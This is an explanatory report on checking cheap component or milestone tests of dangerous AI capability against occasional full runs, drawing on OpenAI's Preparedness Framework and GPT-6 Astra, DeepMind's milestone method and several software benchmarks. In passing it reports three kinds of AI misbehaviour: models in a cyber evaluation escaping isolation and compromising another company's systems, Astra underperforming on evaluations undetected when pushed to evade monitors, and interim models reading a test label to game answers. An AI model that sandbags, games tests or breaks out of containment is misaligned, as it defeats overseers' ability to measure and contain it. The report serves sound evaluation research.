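# Calibrating component-based predictions of dangerous AI capability against occasional end-to-end runs

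## Component tests, full runs and what it means to calibrate one against the other

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could carry out, or help someone carry out, a project that causes serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or building a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these evaluations, usually before a new model is released, and the results help determine which safeguards the model needs.

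*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous only if it weakens a constraint that kept a particular actor from causing a particular harm. Skill at a hard task is not enough by itself. A model that explains uranium enrichment well gives most people nothing they can use, because they have no centrifuges or fissile material, but it might help a state with a civilian nuclear industry get past a real bottleneck. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for misuse, defines dangerous capability in much the same way, as the ability to advance an adversary along a misuse path. Such a capability creates the potential for harm, but whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the model's output.

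Evaluators start from a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, derives capability thresholds from its threat models. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The pathway is the ordered set of steps from the actor's intention to the harmful outcome. OpenAI divides the biological pathway into five stages, from ideation to release, and tests how well a model supplies sensitive information at each stage.

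A component battery is a set of separate tests like this, each covering one step or skill. A full run is one start-to-finish attempt at the pathway, or at a safe stand-in for it, without resets.

### Why evaluators split the pathway

Convenience is part of the reason. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts automated tests, which evaluators can run at scale with little supervision, with trials that compare people working with a model to a control group working without it. These trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI assistance than with a comparison resource such as the internet. They need recruits, supervision and time.

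Component tests also have a statistical advantage. Suppose a model passes each of the first two steps of a pathway one time in ten. Of 100 full runs, about ten reach the second step and about one passes it, so nearly all the effort goes into measuring the first step. If evaluators start the model at the second step instead, every run tests that step.

The drawback of component tests is that somebody has to combine their results to estimate performance on the whole task. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that evaluations typically capture narrow skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that biological and chemical tests mostly assess single tools, while a real project might involve several AI systems in one workflow, so it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

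### Why full runs are scarce

Running the whole pathway many times would remove most of this uncertainty, but evaluators can rarely do this, for reasons that vary a good deal between domains.

In cybersecurity, the usual stand-in is a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges as simulated networks in which a model must work through a sequence of attack steps from initial access onwards. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours 18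 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, while experts had spent five months building the range. Once a range exists, a dozen more runs on it are affordable, but testing a different pathway may need another five months of work. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists the main gaps between the test and a real attack: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

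In biology, every full run is expensive because people must do the laboratory work. CSIS cites one trial that needed 153 participants to test models from mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish their findings, also risk violating national security laws or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. They often use "benign proxy tasks" instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, that resemble the harmful procedure. Even proxy tasks are mostly unavailable for nuclear weapons, and OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

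A realistic test can also cause damage. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised another company's systems.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time before deployment. An evaluator with little time will run whichever battery of tests is ready.

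### From stage rates to a prediction

When full runs are scarce and component results are plentiful, evaluators can use the component results to estimate full-run success, which is called a component-based prediction. The simplest version multiplies the success rates of the components.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents that do long software tasks, defines the stage success rate as the chance of passing a step, given that the earlier steps are complete. To measure this rate for a later step, evaluators start the model from a checkpoint, a prepared state that treats the earlier steps as already done. They must fix the state of the environment, how much history the model sees, what information they reveal to it, and how much time and computing it may use. A model that starts at step three with a tidy workspace and a one-line statement of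 the goal has an easier job than a model that arrives there after six hours of its own trial and error, so the success rates measured for step three in these two situations can differ widely.

Now take a pathway with four stages, and let S₁ to S₄ stand for passing each of them. The chain rule of probability gives

P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃ and S₄) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃)

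where the upright bar means "given". This is an identity. It holds for any four events, however strongly they depend on one another, so multiplication as such does not require the stages to be independent. But the factors on the right are rates within natural, unbroken runs, and what the evaluator has is a set of rates measured from checkpoints. Call these q₁ to q₄. Putting them in place of the natural rates gives the product prediction:

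predicted success = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄

In an invented example that will be used again later, a model has stage success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 25.2 percent for full runs, or about five successes in 20. The evaluators make 20 full runs and see two successes, a rate of 10 percent.

Most of the gap between the stage rates and that 10 percent comes from multiplying the rates together. The average stage rate is above 70 percent, yet a model with exactly those rates would still fail three full runs out of four. Peng and colleagues stress this point because people are quick to take a low full-run score as proof that a model cannot handle long tasks. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a similar case from ordinary research, a benchmark of complete scientific projects on which no published agent finished more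 than 3 percent of the tasks, even where the average completion rate per step was about 70 percent. A typical task has eight steps, and eight steps at 70 percent each multiply to about 6 percent, so compounding could account for most of the drop. In the invented example, only the fall from 25 percent to 10 percent still needs explaining.

### What the product takes for granted

The prediction's accuracy depends on two substitutions. The first equates success on the pathway with passing all four stages in order, and the second uses checkpoint rates in place of natural ones. Together they rely on four assumptions.

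Multiplying the stage success rates assumes that every stage is required. If the model finds a way around stage three, it can complete runs even when it would have failed that stage, so the product will be too low. Without stage three, the prediction in the invented example is 36 percent.

The stages must follow a fixed order because each rate is conditional on the stages before it. If a model does stage three before stage two, nobody has measured the rates that apply.

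The checkpoints must be compatible, meaning that the state in which the model leaves one stage matches the state evaluators prepared for the start of the next. This is the assumption most likely to fail without anyone noticing. Evaluators commonly build a checkpoint from an expert's reference solution. A model may complete stage two in a valid way that leads somewhere else, and then the 0.7 for stage three applies to a situation that no run reaches. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their privileges, is an example. It tests whether a model selects the right skill and, separately, whether the model uses that skill within bounds. The two tests use different sets of queries, and the second gives the model the correct skill. Multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end estimate below 15 percent for every model. *FORTIS* labels this an optimistic upper bound that assumes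 independence and ignores errors carried over from the selection stage. The label is mostly fair, but the figure is still a prediction because it comes from two separate tests rather than joined runs.

Finally, multiplying the stage rates works only if a model that fails a stage gets no further attempts beyond those the stage test allowed. Retries within the test are not a problem, because the measured rate already includes them. But if the model in the example gets one more independent attempt at stage four, that stage's rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the prediction rises from 25.2 to 37.8 percent. For pathways with branches, retries or repairs, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating the transitions between states instead of multiplying stage rates.

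They also warn against averaging stage scores across tasks before multiplying. If one two-stage task has success rates of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.1 and 0.1, averaging each stage first gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Multiplying within each task and then averaging gives the right answer, 41 percent. A battery that reports only average scores per skill omits the per-task rates this calculation needs.

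### Three uses of a validation run

A validation run is a full run that evaluators make to check a component-based prediction. People also want such runs to serve other purposes, and different purposes call for different designs.

Checking means only finding out whether the prediction was right. The evaluators must fix the prediction before the runs begin, as Peng and colleagues urge, because otherwise they could too easily redraw the stages afterwards until the product fits the results. In the invented example, the prediction looks about two and a half times too high, though with 20 runs some of the gap may be luck.

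Correcting goes further than checking by using the error to adjust later predictions. The correction factor is observed full-run success divided by predicted success, here 0.10 / 0.252, or about 0.4. If the battery predicts 50 percent for the next model, the corrected estimate is about 20 percent. The correction can be made without knowing why the first prediction failed, but it assumes that the next one will be off by the same proportion, which is a much stronger assumption than any the check required.

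Evaluators also need to find out why the prediction was wrong. The pathway may require work that no component test covers (a missing step), or success may be lost because steps are done together (an integration cost). Two successes in 20 runs is consistent with either explanation. The residual, the logarithm of predicted over observed success, measures only the size of the mismatch. To identify the cause, evaluators need records of how far each run got, and usually further experiments that change one thing at a time. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, shows why the success rate alone is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be poor at reusing something it had obtained earlier in a task, but checkpoint evidence showed that it had mostly never got far enough to have anything to reuse.

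End-to-end runs used to check a prediction should be as natural as possible, with realistic budgets and no interference, whereas runs used to explain a result need states that evaluators can replay and modify. Twenty runs designed for one purpose may therefore be poorly suited to the other.

### Calibration is not elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tooling and tuning that evaluators do to bring out a model's full ability. Calibration adjusts predicted success to match observed success. Evaluators can do well at one and badly at the other.

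Component tests can predict the results of full runs perfectly and still understate what a model can do. If evaluators give the model clumsy tools, it could do poorly on the component tests and then fail full runs at exactly the predicted rate, yet an attacker with better tools could do far better than either result. Modest gains at each stage multiply. If better tools lifted the four rates in the example to 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the predicted success rate would rise from 25 to 58 percent with no change to the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes reports of third parties getting stronger cyber performance out of some models than pre-deployment testing had found. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says much the same about the worst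 behaviour that any assessment finds.

Uneven elicitation can also look like a calibration error. If engineers spend a month tuning the agent for the full run and an afternoon on the component tests, observed success may well exceed the prediction because of the extra tuning, not because of how the steps combine. Peng and colleagues therefore require the component tests and the full run to use the same agent, meaning the same model, prompt, tools, memory and surrounding software.

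Evaluators can weigh the two kinds of evidence in three broad ways. They can rely on cheap component tests and validate them occasionally, which is the intended purpose of OpenAI's pairing of "scalable evaluations" with "deep dives". They can give full runs the most weight. Where full runs are rarely possible, they can have experts build a risk model around whatever component results exist. The best choice depends on what evaluators can learn from a mismatch between prediction and full run, how few full runs are enough to correct an estimate, whether a full run should count as ground truth, and how soon a calibration becomes outdated as models change.

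## The case for cheap component tests with occasional full runs

The argument for relying mainly on component tests starts with how often companies release new models. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of its revised policy, that it could now improve its models without a major new training run each time, so new versions arrived faster than experts could examine them. The company would build automated tests to keep pace with releases, and experts would continue slower "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

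### OpenAI's two tiers

In the policy, OpenAI calls the automated tests scalable evaluations. Each test measures a proxy for a dangerous capability, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. It has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that OpenAI treats as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI wants the tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). A deep dive is any further work that helps validate the tests' findings, such as an expert's attempt to misuse the model, a consultation with specialists or a laboratory study by an outside group. It doesn't have to include a full run.

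OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model covered by the policy before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or recommend a deep dive if it needs more evidence. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, and OpenAI can release the model without a deep dive. In the policy's introduction, OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives", but the policy doesn't specify how often they must happen.

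This second version still appears to be in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The company confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the policy. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its newer training safeguards at the end of September.

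OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the two tiers but cautions that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while passing them does not establish that it has. The automated tests therefore work as screening, like a cheap medical test that sends only some patients on to a specialist. A model with a low score is cleared, and one with a high score needs a closer look. This screening works well as long as the automated tests rarely miss a model that has reached the threshold.

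### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) firmly concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached the level.

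OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the many repairs the automated tests had needed by then. OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests because they were saturated: models scored too high on them to be told apart. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that one. Staff therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

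The new version dealt with the worry about memory, but it was still built around known flaws, while the Critical level concerns unknown flaws and unguided work. The hands-on attempts came closer to that level. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools for a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but a rule barred them from contributing ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took no more than 12 hours to produce a working attack on the operating system.

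In these attempts, the model did all the steps in a row on real targets. The expert reviewers also caught the problem with the browser copy, which an automatic grader might well have missed. But OpenAI reported successes on two targets and no success rate, so the attempts show that Astra can do this but not how often it succeeds. There was also no component-based prediction to compare them with, so they checked a yes-or-no conclusion rather than calibrating a prediction.

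Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's experts had let the model work for more than a day with up to 64 subordinate agents, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of targets may explain the rest. Either way, generalising from two targets to "many" hardened systems required judgement, which the policy allows.

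### The milestone method

Astra's full attempts succeeded. A series of failures is harder to interpret, because ten failures in a row are compatible with both a success rate of one in twenty and one in a million. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to handle this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested models much weaker than today's, but their method is still the clearest worked example of the component approach.

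They started with full runs. If any succeeded, they used the share that succeeded as the estimate. If none did, they divided the task into milestones that the agent had to reach in a fixed order, started the agent several times from a checkpoint at each milestone, and multiplied the success rates. This is the product prediction from the previous section.

Where the agent made no progress on a milestone either, an expert stepped in. At each turn the model produced several candidate actions, ranked by the probability it assigned them, and the expert took the first one likely to help. Taking candidate number *i* multiplied the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), or 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If this failed too, the researchers calculated, token by token, the probability that the model would produce a human-written solution.

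The milestones are the part of the method worth defending. The fallbacks nearly always yield a number, but each is less informative than the last. The expert method puts the model's chance of success at 1 in 1,024 even if its first candidate is right at every one of ten turns. The probability of the human solution is only a lower bound on the model's chance of success, and probably a very low one, because many other solutions would also work.

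*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) revisits one of the original results. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones. From these forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound on full-run success of less than one in 2,700. For each milestone separately, they had started by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Given the failures, the full-run success rate had a 97.5 percent probability of lying below the bound. Evaluators using only full runs would need about 10,000 failures in a row to reach the same bound from the same kind of starting assumption.

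Some of this very large saving depends on the assumption that uncertainty about one milestone is unrelated to uncertainty about the others. If clumsy tools held the model back at all four milestones, all four rates could be at the top of their plausible range together, at about 28 percent each, and the bound would rise to roughly one in 150.

The bound also covers only a single attempt. Someone who could make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a one in 2,700 chance of success, would have a 31 percent chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that Phuong and colleagues offered no guarantee for repeated attempts, and it cites later tests in which milestone estimates were below the true full-run rate.

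### Why the advantage grows as success becomes rarer

When the model sometimes passes each milestone, the gain in precision is easy to calculate. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1/20, so that one full run in 400 succeeds. The evaluators have enough compute for 100 full runs.

If they spend it on full runs, only about five of the 100 reach the second milestone. There is a 78 percent chance that all 100 fail, which gives an estimate of zero. Even a single success gives an estimate of 1 percent, four times the true rate.

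Alternatively, they can test each milestone 100 times. Each milestone is about half the task, so the computing bill is about the same, and they can expect around five successes at each. With *q* = 1/20 for the milestone rate, *P* = *q*² for the full-run rate and *n* = 100 trials, the variances of the two estimates are

full runs: *P*(1 − *P*)/*n* ≈ 0.0000249

milestones: (*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)² − *q*⁴ ≈ 0.0000026

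The milestone estimate has roughly nine and a half times less variance. This comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because it assumes that every full run uses enough compute for both halves of the task. If evaluators can recognise a failure at the first milestone and stop there, the same compute is enough for about 190 full runs, and the advantage falls to about five times.

The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is. The precision of an estimated rate depends mostly on how many successes the evaluators see. In full runs that number shrinks with the product of the stage rates, and in milestone tests it shrinks only with each rate separately. For two equal milestones and 100 trials:

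| Success rate at each milestone | Full-run success rate | How many times less variance the milestone estimate has |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 1/5 | 1/25 | 2.9 |
| 1/20 | 1/400 | 9.6 |
| 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 34 |

Milestones barely improve precision for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, so full runs are a good way to measure it. Milestones help most when successes are rare, and rare successes matter when the harm is so severe that even one would be a disaster. Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions of the task. At a full-run success rate of 1 in 400, going from eight milestones to sixteen cuts the variance by less than a fifth. Evaluators can therefore use only a few milestones, which also means fewer prepared states that might be unrealistic.

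Low variance means only that repeated estimates would agree with one another. If the model has a way around the second milestone, the milestone estimate will be wrong by about the same amount every time. A few full runs can help detect such an error, even though they cannot measure a rate as low as the predicted 1 in 400. If that prediction is right, 20 full runs have about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one success and about a 0.1 percent chance of producing two, so two successes would be strong evidence that the battery's estimate is far too low. Twenty failures would be very weak evidence about whether it is too high. The component tests therefore supply the estimate, and the full runs check for underestimation, which is the more dangerous error.

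### Speed, repetition and the weakest step

A company with a release date needs a timely answer more than a precise one. OpenAI tightened its security around Astra after a few days of testing, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. If it had waited for the full assessment, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

Automated tests are also easy to repeat under the same conditions, so evaluators can compare models and see how quickly a capability is growing. On an internal test with 22 targets, for example, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. Repeating a 29-hour supervised attempt on every earlier model would be much harder. But a test is useful for these comparisons only until models solve nearly all of it. Astra's system card introduced a benchmark of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and Astra solved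 99.2 percent of it within four tries. A test that has to be replaced after one or two models takes more work than it first appears to.

Component tests also show which step holds a model back. On Irregular's set of short challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, 100 percent in simulated network attacks and 52 percent in evasion. If a pathway required all three, evaluators would know to watch evasion, since the other two rates can't rise. An increase in evasion from 52 to 90 percent would multiply the product of the three rates by 1.7.

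A final success rate alone can hide the weak step, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Beyond End-to-End Success*.

### Models that score too low to get a check

The two-tier arrangement has a serious weakness if evaluators order a deep dive only after high component scores. They can find out that the component tests overestimated a model's capability, but not that the tests underestimated it, because low-scoring models never get a deep dive. The company could do deep dives for years, find that every one confirmed the component tests, and still not know how often those tests miss a dangerous model.

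Low readings are a realistic worry because alternative routes and weak elicitation both push component estimates down, and a model can also lower them deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on evaluations without detection. The system card also reports that Astra scored zero on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, although the weaker Sol had scored 7.6 percent. The indicative threshold was 30 percent. OpenAI was already retiring the test, partly because some interim versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test environment how many correct answers to look for. The score may not mean much, but a drop to zero in a stronger model deserves an explanation, and a rule triggered only by high scores would not prompt an investigation.

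Defenders of this approach can reply that evaluators should design component tests to err on the high side, as OpenAI does to some extent. It counts a model's refusal to answer a biology question as a correct answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent, above the threshold of 80. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High biological capability, and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This margin can compensate for moderate errors, but it does little when the tests omit an easy route and therefore give an estimate ten times too low.

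The Safety Advisory Group can also order a deep dive on a low-scoring model, but it has little reason to when every score looks reassuring and a release is close. It would be better to order some deep dives regardless of the scores.

One way to choose which models get a full run is to follow a schedule, such as every fourth major model. If the component tests have a persistent bias that a full run can reveal, evaluators will find it within four releases. But everyone knows which model is next, so the company may prepare that one with unusual care. A sudden jump in capability may also fall between full runs.

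Random selection avoids the first problem. Suppose each low-scoring model has a one-in-five chance of a full check. A dangerous model with low scores would still have an 80 percent chance of being released without one, but the chance of checking at least one of these models rises to 67 percent after five such releases and 89 percent after ten. The checked models are also a fair sample of all low scorers. If evaluators check every high scorer and a random one in five low scorers, they can weight each low scorer's result by five and get an unbiased estimate of how often the battery is wrong overall. Checks triggered by high scores cannot provide that estimate because they never test the low scorers.

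The drawback is that evaluators use expensive full runs on models that are probably harmless. Evidence from robotics suggests that they could often put those runs to better use. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, studied a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole, with a separate controller for each of four phases. For each new version of a controller, they compared its individual score with the old version's. If the scores differed by at least ten percentage points, they trusted the comparison. Otherwise they ran the whole task. Over 48 updates, this rule led to the right decision 81 percent of the time, with half as much testing as running the whole task for every update. Relying only on individual scores led to the right decision 75 percent of the time, as did always running the whole task.

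The margin is only three decisions out of 48. Full testing also did worse than it might have, largely because its rule allowed drops of up to five points while the answer key allowed none. Still, using the full tests on close calls worked better than using the same number on cases chosen at random.

Qin and colleagues could trust large differences between individual scores because they had already found a correlation of 0.94 between those scores and whole-task success when they varied a controller's quality directly. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities seldom have comparable evidence. Until they do, it makes sense to choose a good share of the full runs at random, and to concentrate on close calls only once they know how the component tests tend to err.

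## The case for giving full runs the main weight

A rival view is that full runs should decide, because evaluators seldom understand the errors in component tests well enough to rely on those tests when a mistake could kill many people. If a model completes the pathway, or a faithful stand-in for it, low component scores are no reason to clear it. If it keeps failing, component tests can help explain where it gets stuck, but evaluators should never clear a model solely because the product of its stage success rates is low.

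### The 2024 test of the milestone method

An early experiment supports this view. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method, which multiplies success rates measured from checkpoints to reduce variance. The ten tasks were small exercises in programming, logic and arithmetic, several of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Each subtask needed the result of the one before, which should have suited the method. The experiment used GPT-4o and, for some of the easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo, both of which newer models have long since surpassed.

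The team made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. For the later milestones, they usually started the agent from a state picked at random from its own successful attempts at the previous one. They used a human-written solution only if there were no successful attempts to pick from.

They then counted successful full runs in two ways. The strict count required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone, in the planned order, as well as the right final answer. This count enforces the milestone method's assumptions, and the full-run rate lay within the estimate's 97.5 percent interval on nine of the ten tasks. The other count required only the right final answer. The full-run rate was then higher than the estimate on all ten tasks, and above the interval on seven.

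The table gives the results in percent. The correction factor in the last column is the final-answer rate divided by the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Top of interval | Full runs, strict count | Full runs, final answer only | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | about 30 |
| Debug a script and use its output | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 | 1.1 |
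| Time to run to the Moon | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 | 1.4 |
| Three linked programs | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 | 1.1 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 | 2.0 |
| Analysis of food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 | 1.2 |
| Fibonacci calculations | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 | 1.2 |
| Volume of freon | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 | 1.6 |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 | 1.0 |

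Two of the seven misses, the linked programs and the run to the Moon, are so small that luck could explain them. But on the scavenger hunt and the freon task, the full-run rates were more than 25 points above the top of the interval. More milestone attempts would only have narrowed the interval around the same wrong estimate.

The fallback in which an expert picks the agent's next action did much worse. Its estimates had little relation to the real success rates. The agent completed the doubling task in 96 of 100 runs, but the fallback's estimate of its success rate was 0.4 percent.

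### Why the estimates were too low

The method missed runs that reached the right answer without following the planned milestones. It fit well under the strict count, which suggests that the multiplication was not the main problem.

Some tasks can be done in a different order from the one their subtasks follow. In one of the original tasks from Phuong and colleagues, the agent had to sign up for a web service before installing a piece of software, although either could come first. An agent can also get past a step without solving it. One subtask in the 2024 test had twelve possible answers, so an agent that couldn't work out the right one still had a one in twelve chance of guessing it and carrying on. In another task, the designers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Sometimes the agent made progress but got no credit for it because it forgot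 to submit a result or used the wrong format.

The task with the lowest success rate had a problem with its checkpoints as well. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor. The overall estimate was 0.1 percent when the team started the second milestone from those solutions, and 4.3 percent when they started it from a human-written one. The strict full-run rate was 1 percent, so the estimate was either about a tenth of that rate or about four times it, depending on the checkpoint.

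Højmark and colleagues expected the underestimation to get worse as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones then covers a smaller share of the possible solutions. They still considered the method useful for tasks with only one sensible route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where a person has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. For critical decisions, they advised against every method they had tested except full runs.

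Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. If evaluators overestimate a model, the company may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but further testing will often reveal the mistake. After an underestimate, the company may release the model with weak safeguards and have no reason to test it again. When someone can try many times, a small difference in success rate can also become a large difference in risk. Over 100 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.1 percent gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, while a rate of 3 percent gives about a 95 percent chance.

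The experiment is limited as evidence about dangerous pathways. The tasks were short and harmless, and on nine of them the agent found the right answer in at least a quarter of its runs, often enough for full runs alone to measure the rate. Only the first task in the table had successes as rare as those the method is meant for. That task's correction factor of about 30 depends on three successes in 100 runs, which are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. That range is wide, but all of it lies above 0.3 percent, the top of the milestone interval, so even imprecise full runs were enough to show that the milestone estimate was too low.

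### When separate steps promise too much

Results from two 2026 software benchmarks suggest that the underestimation does not grow with complexity. If it did, agents should beat their component predictions by even more on large projects.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work that may depend on earlier ones. The agent either starts every milestone from the project's correct code (the separate condition) or builds each one on its own earlier work, mistakes included (the continuous condition). Frontier models scored over 80 percent in the separate condition. Across 15 combinations of model and agent software, continuous scores ranged from 13.46 percent to 38.03 percent, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from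 93.2 percent in the separate condition to 21.1 percent in the continuous one.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the cause of the gap is still instructive. The agents added new features at a fairly steady rate, but they also broke working functions faster than they repaired them, so each new milestone started from worse code.

However, these scores are averages that include partial credit, not success rates. Each milestone's score combines the share of required new tests that the agent's code passes with a measure of how much working code the agent broke, so an agent can earn credit on every milestone without finishing any. The highest share of milestones fully completed in the continuous condition was only 13.37 percent.

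For this reason, Peng and colleagues caution that the separate scores are not yet a composed prediction. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of completing each of 14 milestones, the average number per project, multiplying those chances would give about 4 percent. That figure is not comparable with the 38 percent, which is an average score per milestone and not the share of projects completed. The benchmark shows that agents do worse on the same stages in an unbroken run than from clean checkpoints, but it doesn't measure how far off a prediction made by multiplying milestone probabilities would be.

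Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *ChainSWE*. They collected 304 real bugs in 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which later bugs affect some of the same code as earlier ones. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from code with correct fixes for all the earlier bugs, and 36.5 percent when they started from code with their own fixes. The share was lower with their own fixes in all 21 combinations of model and context method.

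The later bugs were no harder when the model started from correct code. GPT-5.5 then fixed 61 percent of the first bugs, 70 percent of the second and 76 percent of the third. When it worked on its own code, it fixed 63, 41 and 28 percent. In the simplest of the three context settings, 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model could fix from correct code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the cause to a single file, an earlier fix had usually left out something that the later one needed. Letting the agent remember its work on earlier bugs barely changed the average.

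The gap is much smaller for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0 percent of chains when working from correct code and in 17.0 percent when working on their own code. The first figure is in effect a composed prediction, because it combines separate tests of the bugs within each chain. The second is the matching full-run result, so the correction factor is 0.85. Whole-chain success fell in 17 of the 21 combinations, stayed the same in two and rose in two. Jin and colleagues attribute the rises to correct early fixes that left useful context for the next bug.

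The drop per bug was probably so much larger because most of it came in chains the agent had already failed. A bad first fix makes the second and third bugs harder, but by then the agent can no longer complete the chain. GPT-5.5's figures fit this explanation. Working on its own code, it fixed 28 percent of third bugs and completed about 23 percent of chains, so most of the third bugs it fixed were in chains with no earlier failure. If a pathway requires every stage, only performance after earlier successes affects the full-run rate, and here that performance was close to the checkpoint rate.

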